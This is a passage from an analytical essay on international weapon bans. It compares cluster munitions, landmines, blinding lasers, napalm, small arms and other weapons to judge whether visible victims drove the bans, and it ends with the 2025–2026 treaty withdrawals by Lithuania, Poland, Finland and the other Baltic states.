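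The United States had set itself such a limit in 2001, when the defence secretary, William Cohen, ordered that submunitions fit for combat use from the 2005 fiscal year must fail less than 1 per cent of the time. American manufacturers found this difficult, and the newer M30 rocket apparently received a waiver that allowed failure rates of 2 per cent at its best ranges and 4 per cent at others. Each M30 carries 404 submunitions, so at 4 per cent a salvo of twelve rockets would leave about 194 duds. In December 2007, the month of the Vienna conference, Congress still relied on the 1 per cent limit when it prohibited exports of cluster munitions that failed more often.

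A failure rate measured on a battlefield also has weaknesses. Researchers can count the duds but must estimate how many submunitions fell, and the rate might differ in another war on different ground. Norwegian People's Aid was also campaigning for a ban, though its co-authors were a government scientist and an independent consultant, and Norway had owned similar weapons. Britain, Slovakia and Switzerland still defended self-destructing submunitions in Wellington, but Borrie judged that most participants found the argument untenable by then.

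### Cross-examination in Dublin

At the Dublin conference in May 2008, MacKay cross-examined governments about their proposed exemptions, often asking King for a technical opinion. Richard Moyes of the charity Landmine Action challenged the case for exempting weapons that contained few submunitions, destroyed themselves or went straight to a visible target. He argued that a better fuze did not change what a cluster munition essentially was, a weapon that spread explosive force across an area.

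MacKay also questioned the opponents of all exemptions, as he had said he would, about what problems a particular weapon had caused or would cause. They had good answers about the M85 but much less to say about sensor-fuzed weapons, which release a few submunitions that each search for a target such as a tank, because armies had hardly used them. The burden of proof was therefore only partly reversed, since critics still had to explain what was wrong with a weapon that had almost no record in war.

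The definition from these talks covers munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It excludes munitions that release flares, smoke or chaff (material that confuses radar), those that produce electrical or electronic effects and, at Britain's insistence, those designed exclusively for air defence. It also has a narrow exemption for weapons with explosive submunitions, which must meet five conditions: the weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each must weigh more than four kilograms, be able to single out one target, and have electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features.

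Governments had proposed several of these features as separate grounds for exemption. The negotiators instead required a weapon to pass all the tests, so an army could not exempt one just by adding a better fuze. The M85 fails partly because it is far too light. The tests' stated purpose is to avoid "indiscriminate area effects" and the risks from unexploded submunitions. Campaigners therefore argued that a weapon with all the listed features could still fall under the ban if it turned out to cause such effects.

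The limits suited some of the governments negotiating them. France wanted to keep APACHE, a weapon for attacking runways, which fell outside the definition because its submunitions each weighed more than the upper limit of 20 kilograms. Germany's SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, artillery shells with two sensor-fuzed submunitions each, passed the tests. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon failed because it contained too many submunitions and they were too light. Its manufacturer, Textron, maintained that it did not cause the humanitarian problems of cluster munitions, since back-up systems would make any dud inert.

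Limiting the number of submunitions has a humanitarian reason, because fewer of them cover less ground and leave fewer duds. The minimum weight is harder to justify. Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, the conference president, and his Irish colleagues settled on four kilograms after midnight, a few hours before they issued the final text. The United States had no delegation in Dublin, so it could not argue for its weapon there.

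Some campaigners thought their own negotiators had conceded too much. The banner in their Dublin headquarters read "NO exceptions, NO delays and NO loopholes", and many of them had spent months helping governments from Africa, Asia and Latin America argue against any exemption. On the second day they heard Moyes, Nash and others welcome a Norwegian proposal that contained one. Moyes and Nash met them the next day to hear their criticism. The negotiators had concluded that refusing to discuss exemptions would leave the discussion to the governments that wanted them. It was also easier for them to get such a narrow result because dozens of states were holding out for no exemptions at all.

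### How Britain came round

In a 2016 article on Britain, Petrova attributes the government's move from opponent to supporter to what she calls rhetorical entrapment and normative enticement. Critics entrap a government by holding it to its public statements until it must change its policy or look insincere. Enticement is the prospect of credit for leading a humanitarian cause.

British ministers had made plenty of statements that their critics could use. The government said it was playing "a leading role on the international stage", and in November 2007 the prime minister, Gordon Brown, said he wanted to ban cluster munitions that caused unacceptable harm. Britain had already given up two models that had no self-destruct mechanism. This made it easier to present the remaining M85 and M73 submunitions as acceptable, but it also committed ministers to judging weapons by the harm they did to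 civilians. After the Vienna report, campaigners could say that the M85 did not meet Britain's own standard for civilian harm.

The campaigners took their case to many audiences. Landmine Action and Oxfam cultivated members of both houses of parliament, and in January 2008 they lobbied three cabinet ministers over breakfast in the foreign secretary's office. Oxfam, which was working closely with the government on the proposed Arms Trade Treaty, could also point out that Britain's stance on cluster munitions threatened the country's reputation as a leader in arms control. In a poll of nearly 2,000 adults commissioned by the campaigners, almost 80 per cent thought Britain should support a treaty banning the use of cluster bombs. On 19 May, as the Dublin conference opened, *The Times* published a letter from retired generals, including Michael Rose and Rupert Smith, calling on the government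 to give up its remaining cluster munitions. Simon Conway of Landmine Action had come up with the idea for the letter.

Two days later, Brown's office said he had told the delegation to work intensively for a ban and had asked the Ministry of Defence to assess the remaining munitions. On 28 May he announced that Britain would support a ban on all cluster bombs, including those in service. Borrie thinks the crucial decision came in the first week. In his view, the British delegation then held out for the best terms it could get on joint operations with the United States.

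Petrova's explanation fits this sequence well, but the British government had other reasons to accept the treaty. Brown's party needed good news because it was heading for defeat in a by-election on 22 May, in a constituency it had previously won by 7,000 votes. Britain also got most of what it wanted on joint operations. The government might have found its public promises easier to abandon if it had been under less political pressure or if the treaty had demanded larger concessions.

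Adam Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* applies the idea of entrapment to 25 years of argument over American landmine policy, in which campaigners and domestic politicians drew officials into debating the harm that mines do. In 2014 the Obama administration announced it would adopt almost all of the global ban. The United States still did not join the treaty, so a government can make concessions under this kind of pressure for decades without signing.

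### Which arguments needed victims?

Campaigners based some arguments on existing rules and others on records of how the weapons had performed. These arguments did not require people who had already been harmed.

| Argument | What it relied on |
|---|---|
| Mines belong with chemical weapons | An existing ban |
| Cluster munitions belong with mines | An existing ban, and similar harm from duds |
| Armies can manage without mines | The history of past wars, and officers' authority |
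| A self-destructing mine is still indiscriminate | An existing rule, and how the mine works |
| The M85 is not reliable enough | Measured failures in the field |
| Britain should give up the M85 | The government's own promises, and the measured failures |

Of the campaigns' methods, reversing the burden of proof is the hardest to classify as dependent on visible victims or not. Negotiators could draft a general ban with blank lines for exceptions before a weapon had injured anyone. But governments had agreed to negotiate because they accepted that cluster munitions were harming civilians, and countries where the weapons had fallen were among the firmest opponents of exceptions. Without that history, governments that wanted to keep their stocks would have had less reason to accept a draft that made them justify each exception.

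Østern and her colleagues measured how often M85 submunitions failed, so their evidence did not depend on casualties. An army could in principle have found the same failure rate on a realistic test range. But the M85's good reputation came from tests, and the researchers could correct that reputation only after Israel had fired the weapon into places where people lived.

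## Were visible victims necessary for a ban, or enough for one?

Mines and cluster munitions both maimed many people, and most states have given up both. These two cases alone cannot show how much the victims mattered, but comparing them with other weapons gives a rough test. Visible victims are not necessary for a ban if governments have banned a weapon that had hurt hardly anyone, and they are not enough for one if a weapon with many visible victims remains lawful.

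### A ban before the casualties

In October 1995 the members of the CCW adopted by consensus a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. It was a preventive ban, which states agree to before a weapon has come into wide use or caused many casualties. At the same meeting, in Vienna, the members failed to agree on mines. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armaments, records that nearly 70 non-governmental organisations followed the proceedings and that the media campaigns were about mines.

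Armies use lasers to measure distances and mark targets, but a strong enough beam can also destroy a person's sight. Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Diplomats at the time put lasers among the weapons of the future, which seemed less urgent than those already in use. When Sweden tried again, with Switzerland, at a Red Cross conference in 1986, a few states with an interest in the weapon opposed them and most of the others thought it was science fiction, according to Doswald-Beck's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996).

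The ICRC, where Louise Doswald-Beck was a lawyer, took up the question and held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. At the first, the experts considered whether anyone was likely to make such weapons in quantity and whether the weapons would blind people. At the second, they studied the technology and the medicine. At the third, they compared blindness with other battle injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that being blind was better than being dead and no worse than losing a limb. At the last meeting, they disagreed about whether blinding soldiers already broke the rule against unnecessary suffering, but the great majority wanted a treaty rule on blinding.

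Governments were harder to persuade. Many officials accepted that civilians deserved protection but doubted that the law could limit the damage an army did to enemy soldiers in combat. The main objection to mines did not apply to lasers, because a soldier aims a laser at a particular person and the beam does not kill.

The ICRC then looked for wider support. In September 1994 it published an eight-page brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and veterans' organisations joined its call. National Red Cross societies lobbied politicians and prompted some public debate. The effort therefore reached beyond experts, but it was far smaller than the landmine campaign. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol. Only the United States opposed any protocol,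 and Human Rights Watch reported that American military lawyers considered intentional blinding lawful.

Two products helped to end the indifference. In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, with a sales leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among the weapon's main uses. An American rifle-mounted laser was also about to go into production. Its stated purpose was to find and jam optical equipment, but it could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, the Pentagon announced that it would prohibit lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and would support negotiations on a ban.

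In Vienna, the few states most concerned worked out the central wording among themselves and presented it to the others as the only possible compromise. The ICRC had wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare. The protocol instead bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind permanently, and still allows range-finders and other lasers that may blind incidentally. Many governments said they would have liked a stricter text.

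The protocol took effect in July 1998. The ICRC's press release, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), called it the first time since the exploding bullets of 1868 that states had outlawed a weapon before its deployment on the battlefield. That may be slightly overstated. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that an American soldier in the Kuwaiti desert in 1991 was looking through a range-finder when he saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker and instantly lost the sight of one eye. The ICRC counted him among the first known victims of a blinding laser. But there was no evidence on laser victims comparable to the ICRC's hospital records on mines, and the organisation used a picture from 1918 for its cover.

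### Did an injury everyone could imagine take the place of victims?

Rosert and Sauer think people's familiarity with blindness helped to make up for their unfamiliarity with laser weapons. People can imagine losing their sight, most dread it, and every society has some experience of caring for the blind. Campaigners against lasers could therefore use photographs of people blinded by an older weapon, gas. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 paper urging diplomats to ban autonomous weapons as they had banned blinding lasers, describes the ICRC's use of these photographs as particularly effective.

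This is partly right, but people could imagine blindness just as well in 1973 and 1986, when governments ignored the proposal. By 1995 they had seen a sales leaflet, and the main opponent had changed its position. The familiar injury made the case easy to explain once officials were listening, but it does not seem to be why they started listening.

Self-interest also counted. The ICRC warned the conference that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Its experts had predicted that rich countries would keep the weapon to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. In Human Rights Watch's account, this reasoning helped convince militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did. They also gave up little, since the ban let them keep all the lasers they were already using.

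Mine victims also contributed indirectly to the ban on blinding lasers. States didn't wait for laser victims, but without mine victims they might not have banned the weapons in 1995. Governments called the review conference because of the outcry over mines, and Doswald-Beck writes that only persistent Swedish pressure kept open the possibility of adding a new protocol. The European Parliament, the Organization of African Unity and an assembly of national parliaments endorsed the laser ban in resolutions on landmines. Senator Leahy and Congressman Evans, who had stopped American mine exports, were among the first politicians in Washington to press for the laser ban.

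### Napalm and cluster munitions

American aircraft dropped cluster munitions on Laos from the 1960s, and the duds kept killing people long after the bombing stopped. Several governments proposed a ban in the 1970s, but none came until 2008. The same governments were more successful with napalm, a jellied petrol that sticks to whatever it hits as it burns. *Salience and the emergence of international norms* (Rosert, 2018) compares the two weapons to explain the difference.

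The comparison is good because the two weapons had so much else in common. Both caused terrible injuries, American forces used both on a huge scale in Vietnam, and diplomats discussed both in the same meetings. Elvira Rosert's explanation is salience, meaning the amount of attention an issue gets. She counted references in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and diplomatic records from 1945 to October 1980.

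| Measure | Napalm compared with cluster munitions |
|---|---|
| Attention in the two newspapers | 7.3 times as much |
| Reported protests and public statements | 14 times as many |
| Statements blaming users, makers or sellers | 8 times as many |
| Attention in UN General Assembly debates | 20.6 times as much |

Napalm became familiar to the public during the Korean War, when daily UN communiqués reported its use in neutral terms. After almost two years of these reports, an article described in detail what napalm had done to one person, and letters and church statements followed. So napalm was already a familiar cause when the United States entered the Vietnam War in force. Anti-war groups picketed over it, and in 1972 newspapers printed the photograph of children running from a napalm attack at Trang Bang. In the coverage that Rosert studied, no report of an anti-war demonstration mentioned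 cluster munitions.

People also wrote about the two weapons differently. Reports on napalm described fire and burns, and one of Rosert's sources said that "people have this thing about being burned to death." Reports on cluster munitions called them destructive and deadly but seldom said what they did to a body. Fear came up often in connection with napalm and only twice with cluster munitions.

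In 1974 seven states, led by Sweden and including Norway and Mexico, were pushing to ban both napalm and cluster munitions. Their proposal on cluster munitions met resistance, and by 1976 they were concentrating on subjects where agreement seemed more likely. By the final negotiations only Mexico was still asking for a ban on cluster munitions. The United States did not give way on napalm until the last days of the 1980 conference, and the Soviet Union followed.

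Two English-language newspapers are a limited measure of world opinion, and Rosert cannot fully separate press attention from the protests that the press was reporting. She does show that attention preceded protest for both weapons, which gives some support to her view that it made protest easier. In her success case, attention led to a restriction on napalm and a bad reputation for it, but not a ban. The 1980 protocol forbids the use of incendiary weapons against civilians and against military targets in the middle of civilian areas, but an army may still drop napalm on troops in open country.

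The comparison is better evidence about victims in general than about visible ones. People in Laos were dying, but few newspaper readers knew what was killing them. Someone who believes in the power of visible victims could fairly say that cluster munitions had none until much later.

A rule on cluster munitions was still slow to come after 1980. In her doctoral research, summarised in HSFK's *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, Rosert proposes that the rules against incendiary weapons and mines held it back, because condemning one weapon can make others look acceptable by comparison. Campaigners hesitated too. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) recount in *Targeting Lethal Weapons* that Handicap International suggested a ban as early as 1998, while Human Rights Watch, Landmine Action and MAG at first wanted only a moratorium. Human Rights Watch thought it difficult to ask for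 new rules when users of the weapon were ignoring the existing ones.

### Plenty of victims and no ban

Small arms are a harder case for the idea that visible victims are enough to bring about a ban. Rifles and pistols kill far more people than mines do, and television shows the dead and wounded every day. In May 1999, two months after the Mine Ban Treaty took effect, campaigners tried to repeat their success with mines by launching the International Action Network on Small Arms in The Hague, with the landmine campaign as their example.

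The slogan "no exceptions, no reservations, no loopholes" did not transfer to small arms. Brem and Rutherford (2001) explain in *Walking Together or Divided Agenda?* that small arms pose more complex problems than mines and call for several kinds of measures at once. Police forces carry the same pistols as gangs, and few governments would consider giving up rifles. A bullet wound doesn't show whether the gun was legal. The obvious targets were therefore illegal trafficking and irresponsible sales, which are controlled through paperwork and policing.

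The campaigners could not agree on what kind of problem small arms were. Amnesty International and the ICRC wanted to treat them as a question of human rights and the laws of war, Oxfam as one of development, and other groups as one of conflict prevention. Human Rights Watch worried about the political damage from fighting the American gun lobby. Governments were divided too. In early 2000, they held their first preparatory meeting for a UN conference on the illicit trade and could not agree on the conference's date and place. The main result of these efforts, the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, regulates international sales of conventional arms but does not ban any class of them.

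Anti-vehicle mines make a closer comparison. They lie in the same roads as anti-personnel mines, and one can kill everyone on a bus. Yet the Mine Ban Treaty bans them only if a person can set them off. Armies valued them more highly, as a defence against tanks, and the injuries they cause to passengers could have come from any large explosion. The campaigners' simplest message, that a footstep should not trigger a weapon, did not cover them. The victims themselves seem unlikely to explain the difference, since villagers killed in a pickup truck are as innocent as those killed on foot.

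Depleted uranium is a dense, slightly radioactive metal that armies use in shells because it goes through armour. Critics blame the dust for cancers and birth defects in places such as southern Iraq. But these illnesses also have other causes and may appear years later, so a doctor who examines a patient cannot say that the shells were responsible. Governments that use the metal have therefore been able to dispute that it has any civilian victims beyond those whom the shells hit. When a mine injures someone, the explosion makes the cause clear immediately. The depleted uranium case is thus little help in judging whether visible victims are enough for a ban, but it shows that recognising someone as a victim depends on being able to establish what harmed them.

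### The organisations that choose the causes

Charli Carpenter (2011) observes in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* that campaigners have helped to ban some weapons since the early 1990s but have overlooked at least as many comparable ones. She attributes much of this to gatekeeper organisations, the leading groups whose adoption of an issue decides whether others take it up. On weapons, the main gatekeepers are the ICRC and Human Rights Watch.

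She compared four weapons. States had banned landmines and blinding lasers, while depleted uranium and autonomous weapons had no serious campaign against them at the time. Each pair contains one weapon with alleged or proven victims and one with practically none, so the presence of victims cannot explain which weapons drew campaigns. The attitude of the gatekeepers can explain the difference. Later events gave this theory some support, as specialists lobbied against autonomous weapons for years with little success until Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012.

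*Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014) reports a series of focus groups in which Carpenter and three colleagues asked practitioners what their organisations look for when choosing issues. The participants worked on human security, the protection of people rather than states. They named five influences: who is promoting an issue, the organisation's own character, the political situation, the features of the issue, and relations with other organisations in the field. When they discussed particular issues, they relied mostly on the last two. For example, another organisation might already "own" the subject, or a partner might object.

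In this account, victims matter early, when campaigners are choosing which causes to take up. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, summarising work by Carpenter and others, list direct harm to vulnerable people and a message that fits in one line among the features thought to attract campaigners. A maimed child may therefore help persuade an organisation that a cause is winnable before any diplomat hears of it. Focus groups have a weakness, though, because people do not always know why they chose as they did, and these participants already belonged to the network under study.

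Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen doubt that gatekeepers have so much power. They studied six disarmament campaigns by mapping links between organisations' websites, interviewing campaigners and tracing careers. They point out that the ICRC did not help to found the landmine campaign and at first preferred self-destructing mines to a ban, so in their view it joined a campaign that was already gaining support. They give more weight to a small circle of professionals who move between organisations and, when one campaign ends, look for another that suits their skills and contacts. This would explain why campaigns on small arms and cluster munitions followed so soon after the mine treaty and used much the same methods.

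The ICRC's late arrival is a fair point against Carpenter, but Human Rights Watch, her other gatekeeper, was one of the campaign's six founders. A bigger problem for her theory is that the ICRC put both napalm and cluster munitions before governments in the 1970s, but won no restrictions on cluster munitions. A gatekeeper's support may get a weapon onto the agenda without getting it into a treaty.

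### Military value, sponsors and the end of the Cold War

Low military value, which helps to explain why France gave up its cluster munitions, may also explain the ban on blinding lasers, since few armies had bought any. Rosert rejects this explanation for napalm, which American commanders used heavily and defended with studies of its effectiveness. But the 1980 protocol still allowed most battlefield uses of napalm, so it is still plausible that states accept narrower rules on the weapons they value more. Borrie (2012), in *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08*, argues more broadly that theories based on states' material interests get in the way of understanding how the cluster munition ban came about. Such theories do not easily explain why some governments changed their minds about their own stocks during the Oslo process.

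Successful bans also had governments willing to lead: Sweden on lasers, Canada on mines, and Norway on cluster munitions. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, lists strategic partnerships, money, uncertainty about policy and the chance to present an issue in a new light among the ingredients of effective campaigns. He counts vague goals and a lack of interested states as obstacles. But seven governments, including Norway, sponsored a proposal to ban cluster munitions in 1974 and then let it drop. Sponsorship also partly results from the other causes, because a government is more likely to lead when it thinks it can win.

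The end of the Cold War made all of this easier. Rosert and Sauer connect the mine ban with a shift in the 1990s from the security of states to the security of individuals, which recast mines, once seen as protecting a border, as a danger to the people living near it. Allies of the United States could also defy it at less risk. Yet governments agreed limits on napalm in 1980, when relations between the superpowers were bad, and they did not ban small arms after 1990, when conditions were as favourable as they were for mines. The timing helps to explain why two bans came in the 1990s, but not why governments chose those weapons.

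### The cases side by side

The table lists the weapons discussed here. Cluster munitions appear twice because their circumstances changed so much. The entries are rough judgements, and specialists would dispute some of them, especially those on military value.

| Weapon | Visible victims | Characteristic injury | Clear category | Military value | Leading sponsor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
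| Anti-personnel mines | Many | Lost foot or leg | Yes | Modest, disputed | Canada | Ban, 1997 |
| Blinding lasers | Almost none | Blindness | Yes, once limited to lasers designed to blind | Unproven | Sweden | Ban on use and transfer, 1995 |
| Napalm and other incendiaries | Many | Burns | Yes | High | Sweden and others | Restrictions, 1980 |
| Cluster munitions, 1970s | Many victims, little seen | None | Partly | High | Sweden and others, until 1976 | No rule |
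| Cluster munitions, 2006–08 | Many | None | Only after long negotiation | High for some armies, falling for others | Norway | Ban, 2008 |
| Anti-vehicle mines | Some, seldom singled out | None | Yes | High | None for a ban | Restrictions only |
| Small arms | Very many | None | No, too many lawful uses | Indispensable | Several, for controls | Controls on sales, 2013 |
| Depleted uranium | Disputed | None | Yes | High against armour | None | No treaty |

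The table is enough to show that visible victims were not always necessary for a ban or always sufficient, because one clear exception disproves either claim. States banned blinding lasers without visible victims, and they have not banned small arms, which have them. A characteristic injury wasn't necessary either, since cluster munitions had none and states still banned them. Every banned weapon in the table had a government willing to lead the effort, but so did some weapons that were not banned.

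It is much harder to say how far victims raise the chances of a ban. The table has eight rows and five possible causes, and several of the causes occur together, so many explanations would fit. The rows are also not independent. The laser ban came out of a conference called about mines, and the campaign against cluster munitions had the mine treaty to copy. Anyone filling in the table already knows which weapons were banned, which makes it tempting to judge that those weapons were never very useful. Campaigners are also partly responsible for making victims visible. Cluster munitions had been killing people for decades before Handicap International began to count the dead.

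Most studies also begin with famous successes, and a weapon that nobody campaigned against leaves researchers little to find. The list of weapons that governments brought to the CCW negotiations in 1978 is a somewhat fairer sample, because they drew it up before anyone knew the result. Rosert lists seven kinds: landmines, incendiary weapons, cluster munitions, small-calibre weapons, fuel-air explosives, dart-like projectiles called flechettes, and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. Only landmines, incendiary weapons and undetectable fragments got a protocol. Of these, only undetectable fragments were banned outright, and they had scarcely any known victims and hardly any army wanted them.

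## Have the bans held, and did visible victims protect them?

Nearly all the states that joined the two treaties remain in them. But in March 2025 Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the first state to leave either treaty, and within a year Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had left the Mine Ban Treaty. The five governments feared Russia and wanted to be free to use the weapons again. Mine victims were as visible as they had been in the 1990s, and Tun Channareth, who had accepted the Nobel Peace Prize for the landmine campaign, was still campaigning. The withdrawals therefore test whether sympathy for victims, which helped campaigners win the bans, can also protect the bans.

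### What the members gave up

By late 2025, 94 members of the Mine Ban Treaty had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million anti-personnel mines in all, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). This is probably the strongest evidence that the treaty changed what states did, although armies might have scrapped some of the older mines anyway. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines, in 2008 and 2010, and still hold stocks. Another 62 members keep some mines for training. Most keep no more than 1,000, but Finland kept more than 12,000.

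Production has also shrunk. About 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, but the monitors' 2025 list of producers had 12, none of them members of the mine ban treaty. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be making or developing mines. The other eight were listed because they had not promised to stop.

Clearance has gone more slowly. In 2014 members set a goal of finishing by 2025, but only five countries completed the work after that. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports that Croatia finished in 2026, after nearly 30 years. Donors give little to help survivors. In 2024 they earmarked $36.4 million for it, 23 per cent less than the year before and about 5 per cent of their spending on mines and other ordnance.

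Some members may also have broken the central rule against using mines. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, where the survivors' movement had begun, of laying new mines along their disputed border. Cambodia denied it.

### Casualties inside and outside the treaty

Recorded casualties fell for more than a decade after monitoring began in 1999, and then rose again as wars spread.

| Year | People recorded as killed or injured |
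|---|---|
| 2001 | 7,987 |
| 2008 | 5,197 |
| 2013 | under 3,500 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

The 2025 total was 10 per cent higher than the year before and the highest since 2020, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). It is a minimum and depends on what researchers can learn from countries at war. An earlier release, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data* (2026), covered only 40 countries, and the researchers expected to revise its figures as more information came in.

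These totals combine several kinds of weapon. Factory-made anti-personnel mines, which members had destroyed by the million, killed or injured 1,540 people in 2024. That was about a quarter of the total and three times as many as in 2020. Improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties. The treaty bans improvised mines that a person can set off, but armed groups make many of them, and only states can join the treaty. The other 2,662 casualties came from anti-vehicle mines, unidentified mines, and explosive remnants such as shells and unexploded submunitions.

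Two countries outside the treaty, Myanmar and Syria, had about half of the casualties.

| Country | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 2,029 | 1,891 |
| Syria | 1,015 | 1,602 |
| All others | 3,235 | 3,436 |

Most of the increase in 2025 was in Syria, where people were going home to mined land. In Myanmar, the army and the militias fighting it both use mines widely, and almost two-thirds of the country's townships now have some contamination, according to the Associated Press.

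The rise in casualties is weak evidence that members have broken their promises, because the place where someone is hurt does not show who laid the mine. Ukraine is a member and had 293 recorded casualties in 2024, but Russia, which is not a member, has mined large parts of the country. Afghanistan, another member, had 624 after decades of war. The rise does support the old American objection that a treaty without the main users would leave much of the problem unsolved.

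### How far did the ban influence the United States?

Defenders of the treaty answer that objection by pointing to its influence on states that never joined. In *Entrapping Gulliver*, Adam Bower describes how American officials could have told their critics that military need came first, but gradually accepted that harm to civilians was the issue and made concessions to reduce the criticism. They looked for alternative technologies and changed military doctrine, tactics and purchasing, which made mines less important to how American forces fought. In Bower's view, the United States had effectively given up anti-personnel mines by 2014, under President Obama.

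The American record up to 2024 fits his account. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States used the banned mines in only one incident after the treaty took effect, in Afghanistan in 2002. It made no new ones and paid more than any other country for mine clearance. But American forces spent most of those years fighting insurgents and had little need for mines to block an advancing army, so the norm may have restrained them partly because it was easy to obey.

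American policy has since changed with each president. The first Trump administration dropped Obama's limits in 2020, and the Biden administration restored them in 2022, with an exception for Korea. On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cancelled the 2022 policy. His memo removes the geographic limits and lets senior commanders decide when to use "non-persistent" mines, which self-destruct but which the treaty also bans. The choice of self-destructing mines suggests that American officials still feel some need to answer the complaint about harm to civilians, as Bower would expect. But the concessions he describes were policies, not legal duties, so one official could reverse them with a memo.

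### American weapons for Ukraine

The Biden administration had already made exceptions for Ukraine. In July 2023 it began sending cluster munitions, using a presidential waiver to get round the law against exporting those that failed to explode more than 1 per cent of the time. The Pentagon put the failure rate of the shells it sent at no more than 2.35 per cent. Neither the United States nor Ukraine had joined the cluster munition treaty, so neither was breaking it.

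Ukraine had, however, promised not to acquire anti-personnel mines. The United States announced a first transfer of them to Ukraine in November 2024, shortly before members of the Mine Ban Treaty met in Siem Reap, Cambodia, to review it. Survivors joined a protest at the conference on 26 November, and a photograph of them appears on the cover of the monitors' next annual report. The United States announced a second transfer in December. It called the transfers a "limited exception" to its policy, which had barred exports since 1992.

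Russia's conduct explains much of the sympathy for Ukraine's request. Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively since its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and around Kherson its forces have scattered them from modified commercial drones, killing dozens of civilians and injuring hundreds, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Signs also grew in 2024 and 2025 that Ukrainian forces were using such mines, though the scale is unclear.

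### Five states leave

In March 2025 ministers from Poland and the Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland's prime minister announced the same aim in April. Members must give six months' notice before leaving.

| State | Gave notice | Left the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
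| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five gave much the same reason. Estonia (2025) told the other members that the security of its region had "drastically deteriorated". Lithuania, which had joined in 2003, wrote in its notice (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2025) that the region's security had fundamentally changed since then. Latvia stressed that it had kept its obligations throughout its membership.

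The military case for leaving the mine ban starts with Russia, which never joined. Defense Magazine's *The Baltics Exit the Ottawa Treaty* says the war in Ukraine made governments reassess the risk of giving up mines while a likely attacker keeps them. Minefields can also slow an invasion while a small country waits for its allies. In the 1990s campaigners could cite the ICRC's study of past wars against claims like this. But in the summer of 2023 dense Russian minefields, which included anti-vehicle mines, helped to stop a Ukrainian offensive. VOV World reports that Robertas Kaunas, Lithuania's defence minister, said his country was leaving to strengthen "deterrence and defense capabilities". Mines could deter Russia even before they were laid, as long as Russia believed that Lithuania could lay them quickly.

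Poland intends to buy nearly 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland has announced that it will make a million from 2028, according to the charity Norwegian People's Aid. Together, these would equal more than a quarter of all the mines that the treaty's members have destroyed. Lithuania said it would start talks on buying or making mines once it had left the treaty. LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025) cites a report that Lithuania and Finland hoped to supply Ukraine as well.

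Raymond Johansen, head of Norwegian People's Aid, called the withdrawals a mistake. He said anti-personnel mines have very limited value in modern war, harm almost only civilians and keep killing long after the fighting ends. MAG acknowledged that Russia's neighbours had legitimate fears, but asked them to keep following the treaty's standards even after leaving it.

Johansen's last point is the strongest, because the casualties in Syria support it. His claim about civilians broadly fits the records, though they probably leave out many soldiers. The claim about military value is the most doubtful after 2023. Even so, it is hard to tell how much anti-personnel mines add to a barrier of anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty had always allowed the five states to keep.

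### Can a member suspend the treaty?

Ukraine could not leave the treaty as its neighbours did, because a member still in an armed conflict when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the conflict ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. Its foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

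The legal objection to suspension is that the treaty has no provision for it and that members promised never to use mines "under any circumstances". A rule about weapons would be of little use if a member could set it aside when a war began. Switzerland decided in October to submit a formal objection, and several other states objected. In December 2025, at their annual meeting in Geneva, the members affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation".

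The treaty's text seems to support the objection, though the result is harsh, because Ukraine may not use mines while Russia, which invaded it, is free to. The members also could not enforce their view. Ukraine did not attend the meeting, and the others asked it to "further engage" with the treaty.

They were milder still about the five withdrawals, for which they expressed "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the text did not reflect how serious the withdrawals were. Human Rights Watch counted at least 22 of the 166 members that had voiced concern about the withdrawals by then. Some delegations in Geneva said they understood the departing states' fears.

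### The cluster munition treaty

In September 2024, Lithuania gave notice that it would leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, nine months before it did the same for the Mine Ban Treaty. Its departure took effect on 6 March 2025. No other member has followed, but this is limited reassurance because most of the states that felt threatened by Russia, including Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland, had never joined.

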